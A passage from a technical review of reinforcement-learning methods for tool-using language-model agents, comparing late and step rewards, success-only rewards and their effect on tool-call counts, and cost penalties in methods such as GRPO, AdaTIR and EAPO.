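| Recorded while a policy was learning | 82.7 → 78.5 | 48.6 → 2.0 | 27.6 |

CQL failed almost completely with late rewards, probably because information about the final reward has to pass back through its estimates one step at a time. The decision transformer's score fell by at most about 10 percent. On the set of average attempts, its late-reward score was no better than that of a model that only imitated the data, so it may have made little use of the returns there. On the other two sets it did much better than imitation, so it must have learned something from the late rewards.

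A second experiment by Chen and colleagues tested whether a model can learn an early decision from a late reward. An agent walks through three rooms and earns a reward at a door in the last room, but only if it picked up a key in the first. After training on 10,000 random attempts, the decision transformer succeeded 94.6 percent of the time and CQL 13.3 percent. A model that imitated only the successful attempts did about as well as the decision transformer, at 95.1 percent. The decision transformer and the imitation model worked because they connect the whole attempt with its result.

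Decision transformers don't always cope this well, as the Atari results of Zhu, Qiu and colleagues showed. But tool plans are short, and the Hopper results give some reason to expect that timing alone has a small effect. In CATP-LLM's ablation, removing the intermediate feedback raised the price of its plans by more than 80 percent, a large effect by comparison.

### Recovering step rewards from totals

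Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, under certain assumptions, learning from total rewards needs about as much data as learning from step rewards, apart from a factor that grows polynomially with the trajectory's length. This gives a theoretical reason to attribute failures with late rewards to the algorithm.

Their method starts with a fixed collection of trajectories and the total reward *R* for each. It looks for a function that assigns a reward to every step so that the steps add up to the known totals as closely as possible:

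$$\hat r=\arg\min_{r\in\mathcal R}\ \sum_{(\tau,R)}\Big(\sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_h,a_h)-R\Big)^2$$

$\mathcal{R}$ is the set of reward functions the learner considers, and *H* is the number of steps. Any method that needs step rewards can then use the estimates.

For example, if a plan with a captioner and a translator costs 0.10, and adding super-resolution raises the cost to 0.40, then super-resolution costs 0.30. These totals don't determine how the 0.10 is split between the captioner and the translator, but the split matters only for plans that use one without the other, and the data contain no such plans.

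Jia and colleagues limit how wrong the estimated rewards can be about a new policy π:

$$\big|J_{\hat r}(\pi)-J(\pi)\big|\ \lesssim\ H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{sa}}\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{|\mathcal D|}}$$

The left side is the difference between the policy's expected total under the estimated rewards and its true expected total. $|\mathcal{D}|$ is the number of trajectories and δ is the chance that the bound fails. Halving the bound takes four times as many trajectories. If plans become twice as long, keeping the same bound takes eight times as many.

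The coefficient *C*<sub>sa</sub> measures coverage. It is the largest ratio, across all states and actions, of how often the new policy takes an action in a state to how often the collected data include that action in that state. Suppose a task has ten decisions with two options each, the data come from random choices, and the state doesn't depend on earlier choices. Each option then appears half the time, so the coefficient is at most 2, but any particular sequence of ten choices appears on average once in 1,024 trajectories. Earlier analyses of late rewards often required the data to cover whole sequences, which made learning look far harder.

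Jia and colleagues show that, in well-covered states, errors in the step rewards can't often go unnoticed by cancelling out, with one step too high and another too low. If many trajectories pass through the same state, and the error before that state varies a lot between them, then the error in their totals also varies a lot, and this would show up in the fitting.

The proof requires the true reward function to be among those the learner considers. It also requires each step's reward to depend only on the current state and action. Both assumptions are easy to accept for tool prices, as long as the state includes details such as image size.

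Coverage is harder to achieve with language models. In CATP-LLM, Wu and colleagues define the state as the tokens of the plan so far, so plans with different beginnings never reach the same state. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this problem when they extend their result to learning from preferences. If the state contains all the earlier text, covering every step means covering every trajectory. In theory, late rewards are then still about as good as early ones, but the bound may be too large to guarantee useful learning from either.

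The result also applies only to data collected in advance. CATP-LLM learns from such data, but RLTF and GRPO make new attempts as they learn. For this second setting, *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a problem that existing algorithms can solve in a reasonable number of attempts with step rewards, but that is fundamentally harder with outcome rewards alone.

That difficulty lies mostly in finding out how much each tool contributed to the task score, which CATP-LLM also leaves until the end. Execution cost adds little difficulty because a program can record it during any attempt.

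### Step rewards that count the same thing repeatedly

Jia and colleagues also study two ways of turning final results into step rewards. The first uses an action's Q-value, which is the expected return if the planner takes the action and then follows a reference policy. The second uses the action's advantage, which is its Q-value minus the return expected before the action. They prove that rewarding each action by its advantage leaves the best policy unchanged, whatever the reference policy. Rewarding it by its Q-value can produce a policy whose total reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at least one third below the best.

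In the original photograph task, one possible reference policy calls the captioner and the translator if they haven't run yet, then ends the plan. Plan A's Q-values are 0.30, 0.33 and 0.35, which add up to 0.98. Plan B's are 0.16, 0.31, 0.34 and 0.36, which add up to 1.17. Plan B gets the higher sum although its real reward is lower, because the sum counts the value of the coming caption once for every action, and Plan B has more actions.

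With advantages, every action in Plan A gets zero because it matches the reference policy. In Plan B, super-resolution gets 0.16 − 0.30 = −0.14, and the other actions get zero. The plans therefore differ by 0.14, the same amount as their real rewards.

CATP-LLM's printed reward makes a similar mistake with cost. At each action, it deducts the cost of the whole plan so far, including tools that the planner has already paid for. For Plan B, the charges before weighting are 0.30 after super-resolution, 0.36 after the captioner, 0.40 after the translator and 0.40 again when the plan ends. They add up to 1.46 instead of 0.40. In general, if a plan has *n* tools, the rule counts the cost of the *j*-th tool *n* − *j* + 2 times:

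$$\sum_{i=1}^{n+1}C(p_i)=\sum_{j=1}^{n}(n-j+2)\,c_j$$

This formula leaves out the actions that choose each tool's inputs. Charging for those as well would make the sum even larger. For the third photograph, where Plan A scores 0.60 and Plan B scores 1.00, the repeated charges change which plan is better:

| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost, each tool counted once | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Cost, printed rule | 0.26 | 1.46 |
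| Reward, each tool counted once | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Reward, printed rule | 0.17 | −0.23 |

Under the printed rule, the order of the tools also affects the total charge. Suppose a plan needs two independent tools that cost 0.30 and 0.06. The total charge is 1.02 if the expensive tool comes first and 0.78 if it comes last, even though the plan has the same price either way.

The rule also makes the charge for the next tool depend on the plan's cost so far. Adding a tool of cost *c* to the end of a plan that has already cost *C* increases the total charge by *C* + 2*c*, so even a tool with zero cost would add a large charge late in a high-cost plan. This partly matches Wu and colleagues' original argument that a planner should hold back after calling a high-cost tool. But the extra *C* is the same whatever the next tool's cost, and QoP contains no such charge.

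Both versions of the paper print this equation. If Wu and colleagues' code actually charged marginal costs, the objection doesn't apply to their experiments. If it followed the equation, removing the intermediate feedback in the ablation both delayed the information about cost and reduced the weight on cost. For Plans A and B, the total charge would fall to 38 and 27 percent of its previous size. A planner with a much smaller penalty should spend more whatever the timing, and it should also score a little higher, as this one did.

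One result does suggest a problem with late feedback. The system without intermediate feedback had a QoP of 0.209, against 0.261 for the full system. QoP counts each cost once, as the end-of-plan reward does, so the system without intermediate feedback should have had the higher QoP if training had found the best plans for that reward. Late feedback may have kept training from finding them. But a heavier penalty could also have raised the full system's QoP by offsetting the training method's tendency to produce expensive plans, and the ablation can't separate the two explanations.

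### A comparison that would isolate timing

Comparing four versions of CATP-LLM would be enough to separate them. The table gives the total reward each version would assign to Plans A and B for the third photograph.

| | Whole reward at the end | Costs charged during the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Each cost counted once | A 0.25, B 0.30 | A 0.25, B 0.30 |
| Costs counted as in the printed rule | A 0.17, B −0.23 | A 0.17, B −0.23 |

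If the program followed the equation, the published ablation compares the top-left version with the bottom-right one, so it changes both the timing and the penalty. Comparing the two versions in the same row would show the effect of timing, and comparing the two in the same column would show the effect of a heavier penalty.

All four versions should start from the same model and learn from the same plans. As each version writes a new plan, it should reduce its target return by the rewards received so far, so that early penalties can affect later choices. Training each version five times would take 190 hours, or about eight days, at 9.5 hours per run on the sequential tasks.

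Repeating the test with REINFORCE and reward-to-go would show whether the effect depends on the decision transformer. Repeating it with standard GRPO would help check the code, because the two versions in each row should then give the same results apart from random variation.

### Finer grades at the end of the plan

An experiment that compares "sparse" and "dense" rewards does not test timing if every reward comes at the end, though it may appear to. In *Planner-R1*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained two sizes of the open model Qwen3 to plan trips. The models had seven tools, including flight and hotel searches and a calculator. A plan passed if it had the right format, satisfied every constraint in the user's request and met unstated commonsense constraints, such as not taking two journeys at once.

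They compared three rewards. The coarsest gave 1 for a plan that passed and 0 for anything else. The middle one also gave a point for meeting all the commonsense constraints and another for meeting all the user's constraints. The finest added partial credit for the share of constraints met in each category. For example, a correctly formatted plan that meets all the user's constraints but only seven of eight commonsense constraints gets 0 from the coarsest reward, 1 out of 3 from the middle one and 2.875 out of 5 from the finest.

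The paper describes the finest reward as "process-level", but the model receives it only after finishing the plan. Training uses GRPO without discounting. The experiment therefore tests the effect of grading plans more finely. The table shows the average share of test plans that passed, with 95 percent confidence intervals from five runs.

| Reward | 8-billion-parameter model | 32-billion-parameter model |
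|---|---|---|
| Finest | 39.9 ± 4.3% | 42.3 ± 8.0% |
| Middle | 13.3 ± 23.2% | 44.1 ± 9.4% |
| Coarsest | 0.0 ± 0.0% | 44.3 ± 14.1% |
| Finest to coarsest during training | 27.1 ± 12.6% | 47.0 ± 6.9% |

All five runs of the smaller model collapsed with the coarsest reward, and three of five collapsed with the middle one. The larger model did about equally well with every reward, although its results varied more between runs when the reward was coarser.

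The models' abilities before training probably explain much of this difference. The smaller model initially passed none of the test tasks and produced no valid plans. With the coarsest reward, nearly all its attempts would have scored zero, leaving GRPO with nothing to learn from. The larger model initially passed 0.6 percent of the test tasks. If it had the same chance of passing each training task, about 5 percent of its groups of eight attempts would contain at least one success, or about eight useful groups per pass through the 180 training tasks. That seems to have been enough to get training started.

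Zhu, Jiang and colleagues say that all their rewards have the same best policy. This is true if the model can find a perfect plan, since every task has one and it scores highest under all of them. But unlike marginal charges, these rewards change the totals of imperfect plans. Suppose one strategy always produces the plan that scores 2.875, which never passes, while another passes half the time and otherwise produces a worthless plan. Under the finest reward, the second strategy averages 2.5 and so scores below the first, but it scores higher under the coarsest reward. A finer reward can therefore help a weak model start learning but later favour the wrong kind of plan.

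*Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn, 2024) also gave partial credit at the end. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on puzzles such as rearranging stacks of blocks. A valid plan earns 1. An invalid plan earns the length of the longest unbroken run of actions it shares with a reference plan, divided by the reference plan's length. If the reference plan has 20 actions and the longest shared run is 12, the invalid plan earns 0.6.

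The model had first learned from example plans of 3 to 16 actions. Huang and colleagues then used reinforcement learning on a tenth of a set of problems that needed 17 to 32 actions, and tested the model on the rest. The share of valid plans rose from 34.8 to 41.5 percent. The share of plans that could be carried out in full, whether or not they reached the goal, rose from 42.3 to 51.3 percent. On two new kinds of puzzle, the share of valid plans rose from 0 to 12.5 percent. Training the model to imitate reference plans for the same extra problems helped less.

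These results show that a late reward can improve plans with dozens of actions. They don't show how much the partial credit contributed, because the main comparison is with imitation, not with a reward for valid plans alone. The partial credit also depends on one reference plan, so an almost correct plan that takes another route to the goal may earn very little.

This reward also does not favor shorter plans, since a valid plan receives 1 whether it takes 20 actions or 40.

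## Does rewarding only success make agents use more tools?

A success-only reward doesn't favour shorter plans, and some researchers argue that it also increases tool use during training. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, tool use rose under success-only rewards in some cases and almost disappeared in others. The difference seems to depend largely on whether tool calls were helping the model when training began.

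### How a success-only reward can increase tool use

Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, compare two choices a model has with each question: answering from what it already knows, or calling a tool first. If a correct answer earns *R* and λ is the weight on cost, the best policy calls the tool when

$$P_{\text{tool}}-P_{\text{memory}}\ >\ \frac{\lambda}{R}\,\big(C_{\text{tool}}-C_{\text{memory}}\big)$$

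*P* is the chance of a correct answer and *C* is the cost of each choice. A success-only reward sets λ, the weight on cost, to zero, so any improvement in *P* justifies a tool call. Suppose a model solves a problem 90.0 percent of the time on its own and 90.1 percent after running a program. Under a success-only reward, running the program is the better choice even if it takes an hour.

Training has to find this policy from samples. Suppose GRPO samples four attempts at a problem. One runs a single useful program and succeeds. Another runs the same program, repeats it three times and also succeeds. The other two run nothing and fail. GRPO gives every token in the two successful attempts an advantage of +1, so the three repeats become more likely along with the useful call.

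In other groups, similar repeats will appear in failed attempts, and training will make them less likely. If repeats don't affect success, the increases and decreases should cancel out over many groups. A useless habit reliably becomes more common only if it tends to accompany something that helps, for example if a model's most careful attempts also contain the most repeated checks.

Hu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *PRIOR*, analyse a simplified version of success-only training in which successful trajectories gain probability and failed ones lose it. In slightly different notation, if *u* is the share of attempts that use a tool, it changes at the rate

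$$\frac{du}{dt}=u\,(1-u)\,\big(a_{\text{tool}}-a_{\text{free}}\big)$$

Here *a* is the accuracy of attempts with and without tools. Tool use rises if attempts with tools succeed more often than attempts without them, and falls if they succeed less often.

These equations also limit the rise. All successful attempts at a question gain probability at the same rate, so their relative proportions stay fixed. Suppose half the attempts use a tool and succeed 60 percent of the time, while the rest succeed 40 percent of the time. Then 60 percent of the successful attempts use a tool, so training until the model always succeeds would raise tool use only from 50 to 60 percent.

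Real training can go past this limit because the same weights handle every question. A habit learned on hard problems, where tools help, can carry over to easy ones. GRPO does little to correct the habit on easy problems because it learns nothing from a group whose attempts all succeed. Groups without a useful signal can be common. In one training run, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Learning to Use Tools*, discarded 60.7 percent of their groups because the attempts were all right or all wrong.

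### From 2.2 calls to 6.8

Zeng and colleagues tested this on mathematics with three sizes of Qwen2.5, which could write and run Python programs up to 16 times per problem. The models first learned to imitate example solutions, then trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, using a reward only for correct final answers. During this second stage, the 7-billion-parameter model increased its tool use from 2.2 to 6.8 rounds of calls on AIME competition problems. Tool use rose especially quickly in the 3-billion-parameter model.

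Zeng and colleagues recorded the most tool calls that the models used in any correct attempt at each problem before reinforcement learning. After training, the models' average number of calls was higher than the average of these maximums. Training couldn't have done that only by making each problem's existing successful attempts more or less likely, so habits probably did spread between problems. Failed attempts may also have contributed, because they count towards a model's average number of calls but not towards the maximums.

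The table shows accuracy, with the average number of calls in brackets. GSM8K is a set of grade-school problems. The "original" models had access to tools but had not yet seen the example solutions.

| Model | GSM8K | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, original | 60.7% (1.5) | 10.4% (1.4) | 2.9% (1.5) |
| 7B, success-only reward | 92.3% (2.2) | 40.0% (4.5) | 23.3% (8.6) |
| 7B, then a charge per call | 92.4% (0.3) | 35.8% (2.3) | 24.2% (2.5) |
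| 32B, original | 91.4% (1.0) | 23.3% (1.4) | 15.0% (1.4) |
| 32B, success-only reward | 94.1% (0.5) | 56.9% (3.2) | 54.7% (4.1) |
| 32B, then a charge per call | 94.9% (0.1) | 59.2% (1.5) | 53.3% (1.7) |

The extra calls came with much better results on AIME, so they weren't all waste. After training, the 32B model made fewer calls on the easy GSM8K problems, while its calls on AIME more than doubled. This is roughly what we'd expect if success-only training increases calls where they help. The 7B model fits less well because it made more calls on GSM8K too.

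### A charge of 0.05 per call

Zeng and colleagues then trained these models further with a small penalty for tool calls. A correct answer earned 1 minus 0.05 for each call, and a wrong answer earned −1. This changed what the reward measured but not when the model received it, which was still once, after the attempt.

The penalty for tool calls was mild. A correct answer after 16 calls still earned a reward of 0.2, far more than a wrong one. For a problem the model could solve 40 percent of the time without tools, a first call was worth making if it raised that chance to a little over 41 percent.

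The 7B model's average number of tool calls nevertheless fell from 5.1 to 1.7, while its average accuracy fell by 1.1 points. For the 32B model, Zeng and colleagues report that calls fell from 2.8 to 1.1 and accuracy rose by 0.9 percent, though the figures in their table average to 2.6 calls before the penalty and a gain of 0.6 points. On GSM8K, the 7B model's calls fell from 2.2 to 0.3 with no loss of accuracy, so most of its calls on those problems had been unnecessary.

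The clearest loss was on AIME 2024, where the 7B model's accuracy fell from 40.0 to 35.8 percent, or ten fewer correct answers out of 240 (30 problems, eight attempts each). In separate runs with different group sizes and sampling temperatures, the 7B model scored between 40.0 and 53.3 percent on the same test. Other training choices can therefore shift accuracy by at least as much as this four-point drop, but the drop could also mean that some of the tool calls the model stopped making were useful on hard problems.

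The models trained with the penalty also had more training, because they started from models that had already finished success-only training, and Zeng and colleagues increased the group size from 16 to 32. A cleaner control would continue the success-only training for just as long with groups of 32. More success-only training seems unlikely to reverse a trend that it had produced, but without that control, it is hard to say how much of the fall came from the penalty.

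Group size probably wasn't the main cause. In the separate runs, groups of 8, 16 and 32 all averaged between 4.7 and 5.1 calls. However, the paper is unclear about which reward these runs used. If they included the penalty for tool calls, it barely reduced tool use, which would be hard to reconcile with the main result.

It is also unclear how the penalty for tool calls interacted with DAPO. As Zeng and colleagues print the algorithm, it discards groups in which every answer is correct, which are the groups where a penalty matters most. In a group with failures, the penalty makes little difference. For the four attempts described earlier, the successful attempt with one call would get an advantage of 1.08 and the one with four calls would get 0.92. If the team kept the filter, the fall in calls came from many small differences like this one. If they removed it, they made a further change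 to the training method.

The result is also specific to mathematics with a Python tool. Models can often do arithmetic without the tool, but they need search to find a fact they never learned. In the HiPRAG experiments on search, only 5 to 8 percent of the searches by models trained for success were judged unnecessary. Still, the large fall in calls agrees with the OTC-PO experiments, where an end-of-plan reward for fewer calls also reduced tool use.

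### Success-only training that reduced tool use

Hu and colleagues found that success-only training could raise or lower tool use, depending on the examples a model had learned from. They used a 7B model that answers questions about images and can zoom in or run Python code. They prepared three sets of 2,000 example solutions each. Solutions that used tools made one call in the first set, two or three in the second, and at least four in the third. All three sets also contained the same 500 solutions without tools.

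After learning from one of these sets, each model went through the same success-only training with GRPO. The table shows results on 6,431 test questions before and after that training. The last column is the change in accuracy when the model had access to tools.

| Calls in the examples | Questions with a tool call | Average calls per question | Effect of tools on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 67.7% → 75.0% | 0.82 → 0.99 | −0.3 → 0.0 points |
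| Two or three | 58.5% → 20.8% | 2.33 → 0.63 | −14.7 → −2.9 points |
| Four or more | 50.6% → 5.4% | 2.83 → 0.34 | −20.1 → −2.7 points |

The two models that had learned to make many calls were much less accurate with tools than without them, and training largely taught them to stop calling tools. This fits the equation for *u*. The first model's tool use rose slightly. By the end of training, it called a tool on three quarters of the questions, although its accuracy was 67.67 percent with tools and 67.66 percent without them. The success-only reward did not remove these mostly needless calls.

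Hu and colleagues suspect that the amount of reasoning before each call explains why the examples had such different effects. This reasoning averaged 623 tokens in the examples with one call and 161 in those with at least four. When they kept only the many-call examples with the most reasoning before each call, the resulting model was more accurate after reinforcement learning but did not consistently use tools more often.

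Tool use also grew little in another study on images, *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where a model rewarded only for accuracy stayed near one call per question. *ToolVision* (2026) describes how outcome-only rewards can discourage models from trying tools enough to learn how to use them, the opposite of the problem Zeng and colleagues describe. Using a tool badly lowers a model's chance of success, so training may teach the model to stop using the tool before it has learned the tool's value.

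Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* that their strongest mathematics agents made fewer tool calls than the weaker ones and reasoned longer before each call. More than 70 percent of the strong agents' calls succeeded, a much higher share than for the agents that called tools often.

The strongest agents made fewer tool calls even though the reward included a bonus of 0.1 for each call, up to a limit. Because the reward wasn't success-only, this result doesn't show that success-only rewards reduce tool use. The best training method also penalized very long outputs, which may have discouraged extra calls. The comparison covers different models and methods, so it doesn't show that making fewer calls caused the better results.

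Yu and colleagues also trained a model that had already learned to reason at length before answering. It rarely used tools at the start, and its calls fell to almost zero during training, even with the bonus. The bonus has no effect when no attempt in a group calls a tool. A model's initial behaviour can therefore outweigh a reward that directly favours tool use.

### Do models know when they need a tool?

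A second explanation for unnecessary calls, from Zeng and colleagues, is that models misjudge what they know. They had each model answer every problem 1,024 times without tools and used the share of correct answers to measure the model's knowledge. They then counted its calls when it had access to tools. The number of calls had no consistent relationship with knowledge, although a model with good judgement should call tools less on problems it can already solve. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls on problems it got right more than 90 percent of the time without tools, and made none on some problems it almost never solved.

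Unnecessary calls can also lower accuracy, since their results lengthen the text the model must work with. On GSM8K problems that Gemini 3 Pro could usually solve by itself, its accuracy fell from 98.0 to 86.5 percent with tools. Part of this drop may come from how Zeng and colleagues measured it. They sorted problems by the model's score without tools and seem to have used the same score as the baseline. If so, lucky answers would put some problems in the easy group and raise its baseline.

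To correct the models' supposed misjudgement of what they knew, the team trained them to prefer correct solutions with few tool calls over solutions with many. After this training, a 32B model called ReTool made 82.8 percent fewer calls and was about three points more accurate. But the training directly favours fewer calls, so it would probably reduce them even if the model had not misjudged its knowledge.

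Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, tested what information the models contain. Their benchmark, When2Tool, has tasks that range from easy to almost impossible without a tool. An easy task is multiplying 235 by 48, and a hard one is answering a question about an invented event that the model can't have learned about. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 tool calls on 750 easy tasks.

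For each task, the team recorded whether a model succeeded without tools. They then trained a simple classifier to predict this from the model's hidden states, the internal numbers it computes while reading the task, before it writes anything. Given one task that needed a tool and one that didn't, the classifier ranked them correctly 89 to 96 percent of the time across six models. It may have partly learned which kinds of task are hard, but it also did well among tasks of the same difficulty level.

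The models therefore contained the information but didn't act on it. This weakens Zeng and colleagues' explanation, because a count of tool calls can't distinguish a model that misjudges what it can answer unaided from one that wasn't trained to avoid unnecessary calls. A model trained with no penalty for calls could represent that it can answer a question unaided and still look up the answer.

Prompts didn't solve the problem. When Sun and colleagues told Qwen3-4B that tools were expensive, it also skipped calls it needed. Accuracy fell by 42 points on hard tasks for each call saved per task. It fell by 17 points on easy tasks, so some of the calls skipped there had been useful too. Llama-3.3-70B, by contrast, became slightly more accurate on easy tasks when it made fewer calls.

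Using the classifier worked better. If it predicted that the model didn't need a tool, a program started the model's answer with a sentence stating that no tool was needed, and the model continued from there. This reduced tool calls by 38 percent and accuracy by 1.7 percent. Sun and colleagues didn't retrain the models, so at least some tool overuse can be removed without changing the reward they learned from.

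### Unnecessary calls in a trajectory

Xu and Wang give a real example of how hard it can be to label a tool call as waste. They trained a model with access to a calculator to play Countdown, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. In one puzzle, the target was 44 and the numbers were 99, 11, 46 and 48. The model worked out that 48 − 46 = 2, 99 − 11 = 88 and 88 / 2 = 44. After repeating all three calculations without the calculator, it sent the whole expression to the calculator, got 44 back, and gave its answer.

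The calculator call added nothing to that answer. The model probably learned to make such calls from its training examples, because Xu and Wang had added a confirming call to solutions that were already correct. But its arithmetic wasn't guaranteed to be right, and a check that uses few resources can be worthwhile even if it only occasionally catches a mistake.

The overall results suggest that such calls at least didn't prevent better play. During training with a final-answer reward, average use rose from less than one calculator call per attempt to about one. After 100 training steps, the share of puzzles solved on the first attempt had risen from 35.8 to 56.6 percent. A model trained for as many steps without a calculator reached 50.6 percent, so most of the gain didn't require extra calls. The increase in the use of this helpful tool was also modest, since one call per puzzle is far below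 the 6.8 rounds in Zeng and colleagues' experiment.

Other kinds of waste are easier to identify. *Making Every Tool Call Count* (2026) sorts tool calls into those that repeat earlier work, pursue the wrong goal, use the wrong tool, return evidence that the model never uses, or contribute to the answer. An evaluator needs the whole trajectory to recognise unused evidence, because a result that looks useful at first may turn out not to matter.

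An agent can also waste resources by choosing a more expensive tool than it needs. *EcoAgent-Bench* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) includes a question about who introduced a fourteenth-century system of musical notation. A cheap search and one document are enough to find the answer, John Kukuzelis, at a cost of 82 units. A scripted agent that always started with an expensive research tool found the same answer at a cost of 364 units. A success-only reward would be the same for both trajectories.

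### How often models find the cheapest plan

*CostBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can minimise cost when instructed to. Each task involves planning a trip through a fixed sequence of steps. A model can use a separate tool for each step or combined tools that cover several steps. It receives a full price list, and a combined tool may cost slightly more or less than the separate tools it replaces.

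A task with five steps has 15 possible plans, and one with eight has 127, if there is a combined tool for every run of consecutive steps except the whole task. The table shows how often models completed the shorter tasks and how often their calls exactly matched the cheapest plan.

| Model | Five steps: completed | Five steps: cheapest plan | Eight steps: cheapest plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.1% | 95.5% | 74.8% |
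| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.5% | 83.7% | 35.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.6% | 59.8% | not reported |
| Qwen3-32B | 90.6% | 33.6% | 6.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90.3% | 13.7% | not reported |

The models completed the tasks at similar rates but differed greatly in how well they minimised cost. Under the exact-match standard, a plan that costs even slightly too much counts as a failure. But some of the overspending came from cruder mistakes than small arithmetic errors. Excluding attempts with repeated or extra calls reduced GPT-4o's average excess cost by about 80 percent and DeepSeek-V3.1's by about 90 percent.

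Liu, Qian and colleagues also found that models did better when they listed more of the possible plans before choosing. This suggests that some costly plans come from incomplete planning, which penalizing cost wouldn't necessarily fix. When prices changed partway through a task without warning, GPT-5 matched the cheapest plan only 34.9 percent of the time in the hardest setting.

These models date from 2024 and 2025, but later tests show that models still take more actions than necessary when they succeed. *DetourBench* (November 2026) uses an exhaustive search to find the smallest number of actions that can complete each task. Five models succeeded in 59 to 96 percent of their attempts. In successful attempts, the minimum was on average 80 to 89 percent of the number of actions a model took. The benchmark stops an attempt once it reaches one and a half times the minimum, so very wasteful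 attempts count as failures and don't lower this average.

Some of the extra actions were a reasonable response to missing information. In a separate test, *DetourBench* removed one sentence that pointed models to a useful search page but left the page available. The models then read about three more irrelevant documents per attempt, and their success rate fell by 41 percentage points. The minimum also assumes complete knowledge of the task, which the models didn't have.

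Models that make more tool calls don't reliably do better work. On *OmicsBench* (2026), a set of long bioinformatics tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro made more tool calls than any other model but scored in the bottom half of the models that used the same agent software.

EcoAgent-Bench found both overspending and underspending when models were given a budget and a list of prices. On questions that a cheap search could answer, Gemini 2.5 Pro exceeded its budget 99 percent of the time and Anthropic's Sonnet did so 74 percent of the time. GPT-5.4 spent much less, but often because it gave up or guessed. When asked which comics brand a song on a 1977 album refers to, it spent 228 units on searches and then gave no answer. The research tool would have found the answer, Marvel, for a total of 322 units, within the budget of 480.

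Larger budgets didn't correct these habits. On 115 questions that required the research tool, GPT-5.4 never used it with a small budget and used it three times with the largest. The easy questions didn't require the tool, but Gemini used it on 1.4 percent of them with a small budget and 19.4 percent with the largest. Wu, Gong and colleagues didn't study how these models were trained, so we can't tell from these results whether success-only rewards caused either habit.

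## What goes wrong when cost or individual steps are rewarded

A developer can discourage unnecessary tool calls by penalizing cost or by rewarding useful steps, but both approaches have produced models that scored well in unintended ways. Some stopped using tools they needed, and others added steps that did nothing.

### Small penalties with large effects

GRPO's division by the standard deviation can greatly enlarge the effect of Zeng and colleagues' small penalty of 0.05 per call. Suppose eight attempts at an easy question all succeed, four after one call and four after two. They earn 0.95 and 0.90, with a mean of 0.925 and a standard deviation of 0.025, so their advantages are +1 and −1. Success and failure get these same advantages under a success-only reward when half the attempts fail. GRPO therefore discourages the second call as strongly as it would discourage a wrong answer. A penalty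 of 0.001 per call would have the same effect.

The push against calling tools gets stronger as calls become rarer. If seven of the eight attempts succeed without a tool and one succeeds after a single call, the seven get +0.38 each and the one gets −2.65. Once no attempt calls a tool, the penalty is the same for all of them, and there is no successful call for training to reinforce.

Developers want the model to skip tool calls on questions it can answer alone. But a model that learns to do this can also skip calls on harder questions, where it needs tools.

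One fix is to leave out the division. *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins* (Qin, Tan and colleagues, 2025) does this in its version of GRPO, partly because the division gives extra weight to questions whose attempts all score about the same. In the example, the advantages would then be ±0.025 for the extra call and ±0.5 for success and failure, so a wrong answer would matter twenty times as much as the extra call.

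*AdaTIR* keeps the division but calculates separate advantages for correctness and efficiency. It limits the efficiency advantage to 99 percent of the size of the correctness advantage, plus a tiny constant, then multiplies it by 0.9 and adds it to the correctness advantage. If 12 of 16 attempts are correct, each correct one gets 0.58 for correctness, and efficiency can change that by at most 0.51. A correct answer therefore keeps a positive advantage however many calls it took.

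The method also adjusts for difficulty by penalizing calls only in correct attempts at questions where more than a fifth of the group's attempts succeed. But when every attempt is correct, the correctness advantage is zero and the efficiency term shrinks to at most 0.00009. The model then learns almost nothing from the easiest questions about making fewer calls, so the reduction in calls must come mainly from groups with some failures.

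The savings were still large. Compared with ordinary GRPO, a 7B model's tool calls per problem fell from 0.83 to 0.02 on the grade-school problems of GSM8K, and its accuracy rose from 91.0 to 92.8 percent. On AIME 2024, calls fell from 2.02 to 1.45 and accuracy rose from 33.8 to 37.1 percent. On GSM8K, failure to use a tool caused 92 percent of the errors that the team classified, against 33 percent for the baseline. The number of errors was small, but these shares suggest that the model sometimes relied too much on its own arithmetic.

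The team also tested the same penalty without separate advantages, on a 1.5B model. Training became unstable after about 1,100 steps, and the model solved 20.0 percent of the AIME 2025 problems with an average of 0.27 calls per problem. With separate advantages, it solved 26.7 percent with an average of 0.70 calls. The accuracy gap is only two problems out of 30, so the instability is better evidence for separating the advantages than the accuracy.

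AdaTIR's comparison with OTC-PO is even weaker. OTC-PO's reported 14.2 percent drop in accuracy amounts to one problem, and it was measured with a limit of three calls per problem, while AdaTIR was limited to one. The success-only baseline solved 26.7 percent of the AIME 2025 problems with the one-call limit and 23.3 percent with the three-call limit. AdaTIR also solved 26.7 percent, so at least part of its lead over OTC-PO came from the test conditions.

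### Penalties that come too early

Even a success-only reward can make a model stop using a tool before it has learned to use it well. In *Learning When Not to Act*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue that a strong penalty early in training can have the same effect. They direct this criticism at OTC-PO but did not include OTC-PO in their experiments.

Their own method, Efficient Agentic Policy Optimization (EAPO), makes the penalty depend on how well the model is doing. In every group of 16 attempts, at least two have no access to tools, which shows whether the model can manage alone. EAPO then multiplies each attempt's reward by

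$$d+(1-d)\,e^{-\beta(m-m_{\min})}$$

Here *d* is the share of attempts that failed, *m* is the number of calls, and *m*<sub>min</sub> is the fewest calls in a correct attempt. The constant β controls the strength of the penalty, and Chen and colleagues normally set it to 1.

Suppose one attempt succeeds without tools, so *m*<sub>min</sub> is zero, and another succeeds after two calls. The second attempt keeps 35 percent of its reward if 12 of the 16 attempts are correct, and 89 percent if only two are. The penalty is therefore weak on questions the model can't yet answer and grows as the model improves. Changing β made little difference to performance in the first 25 or so training steps, as expected from this design.

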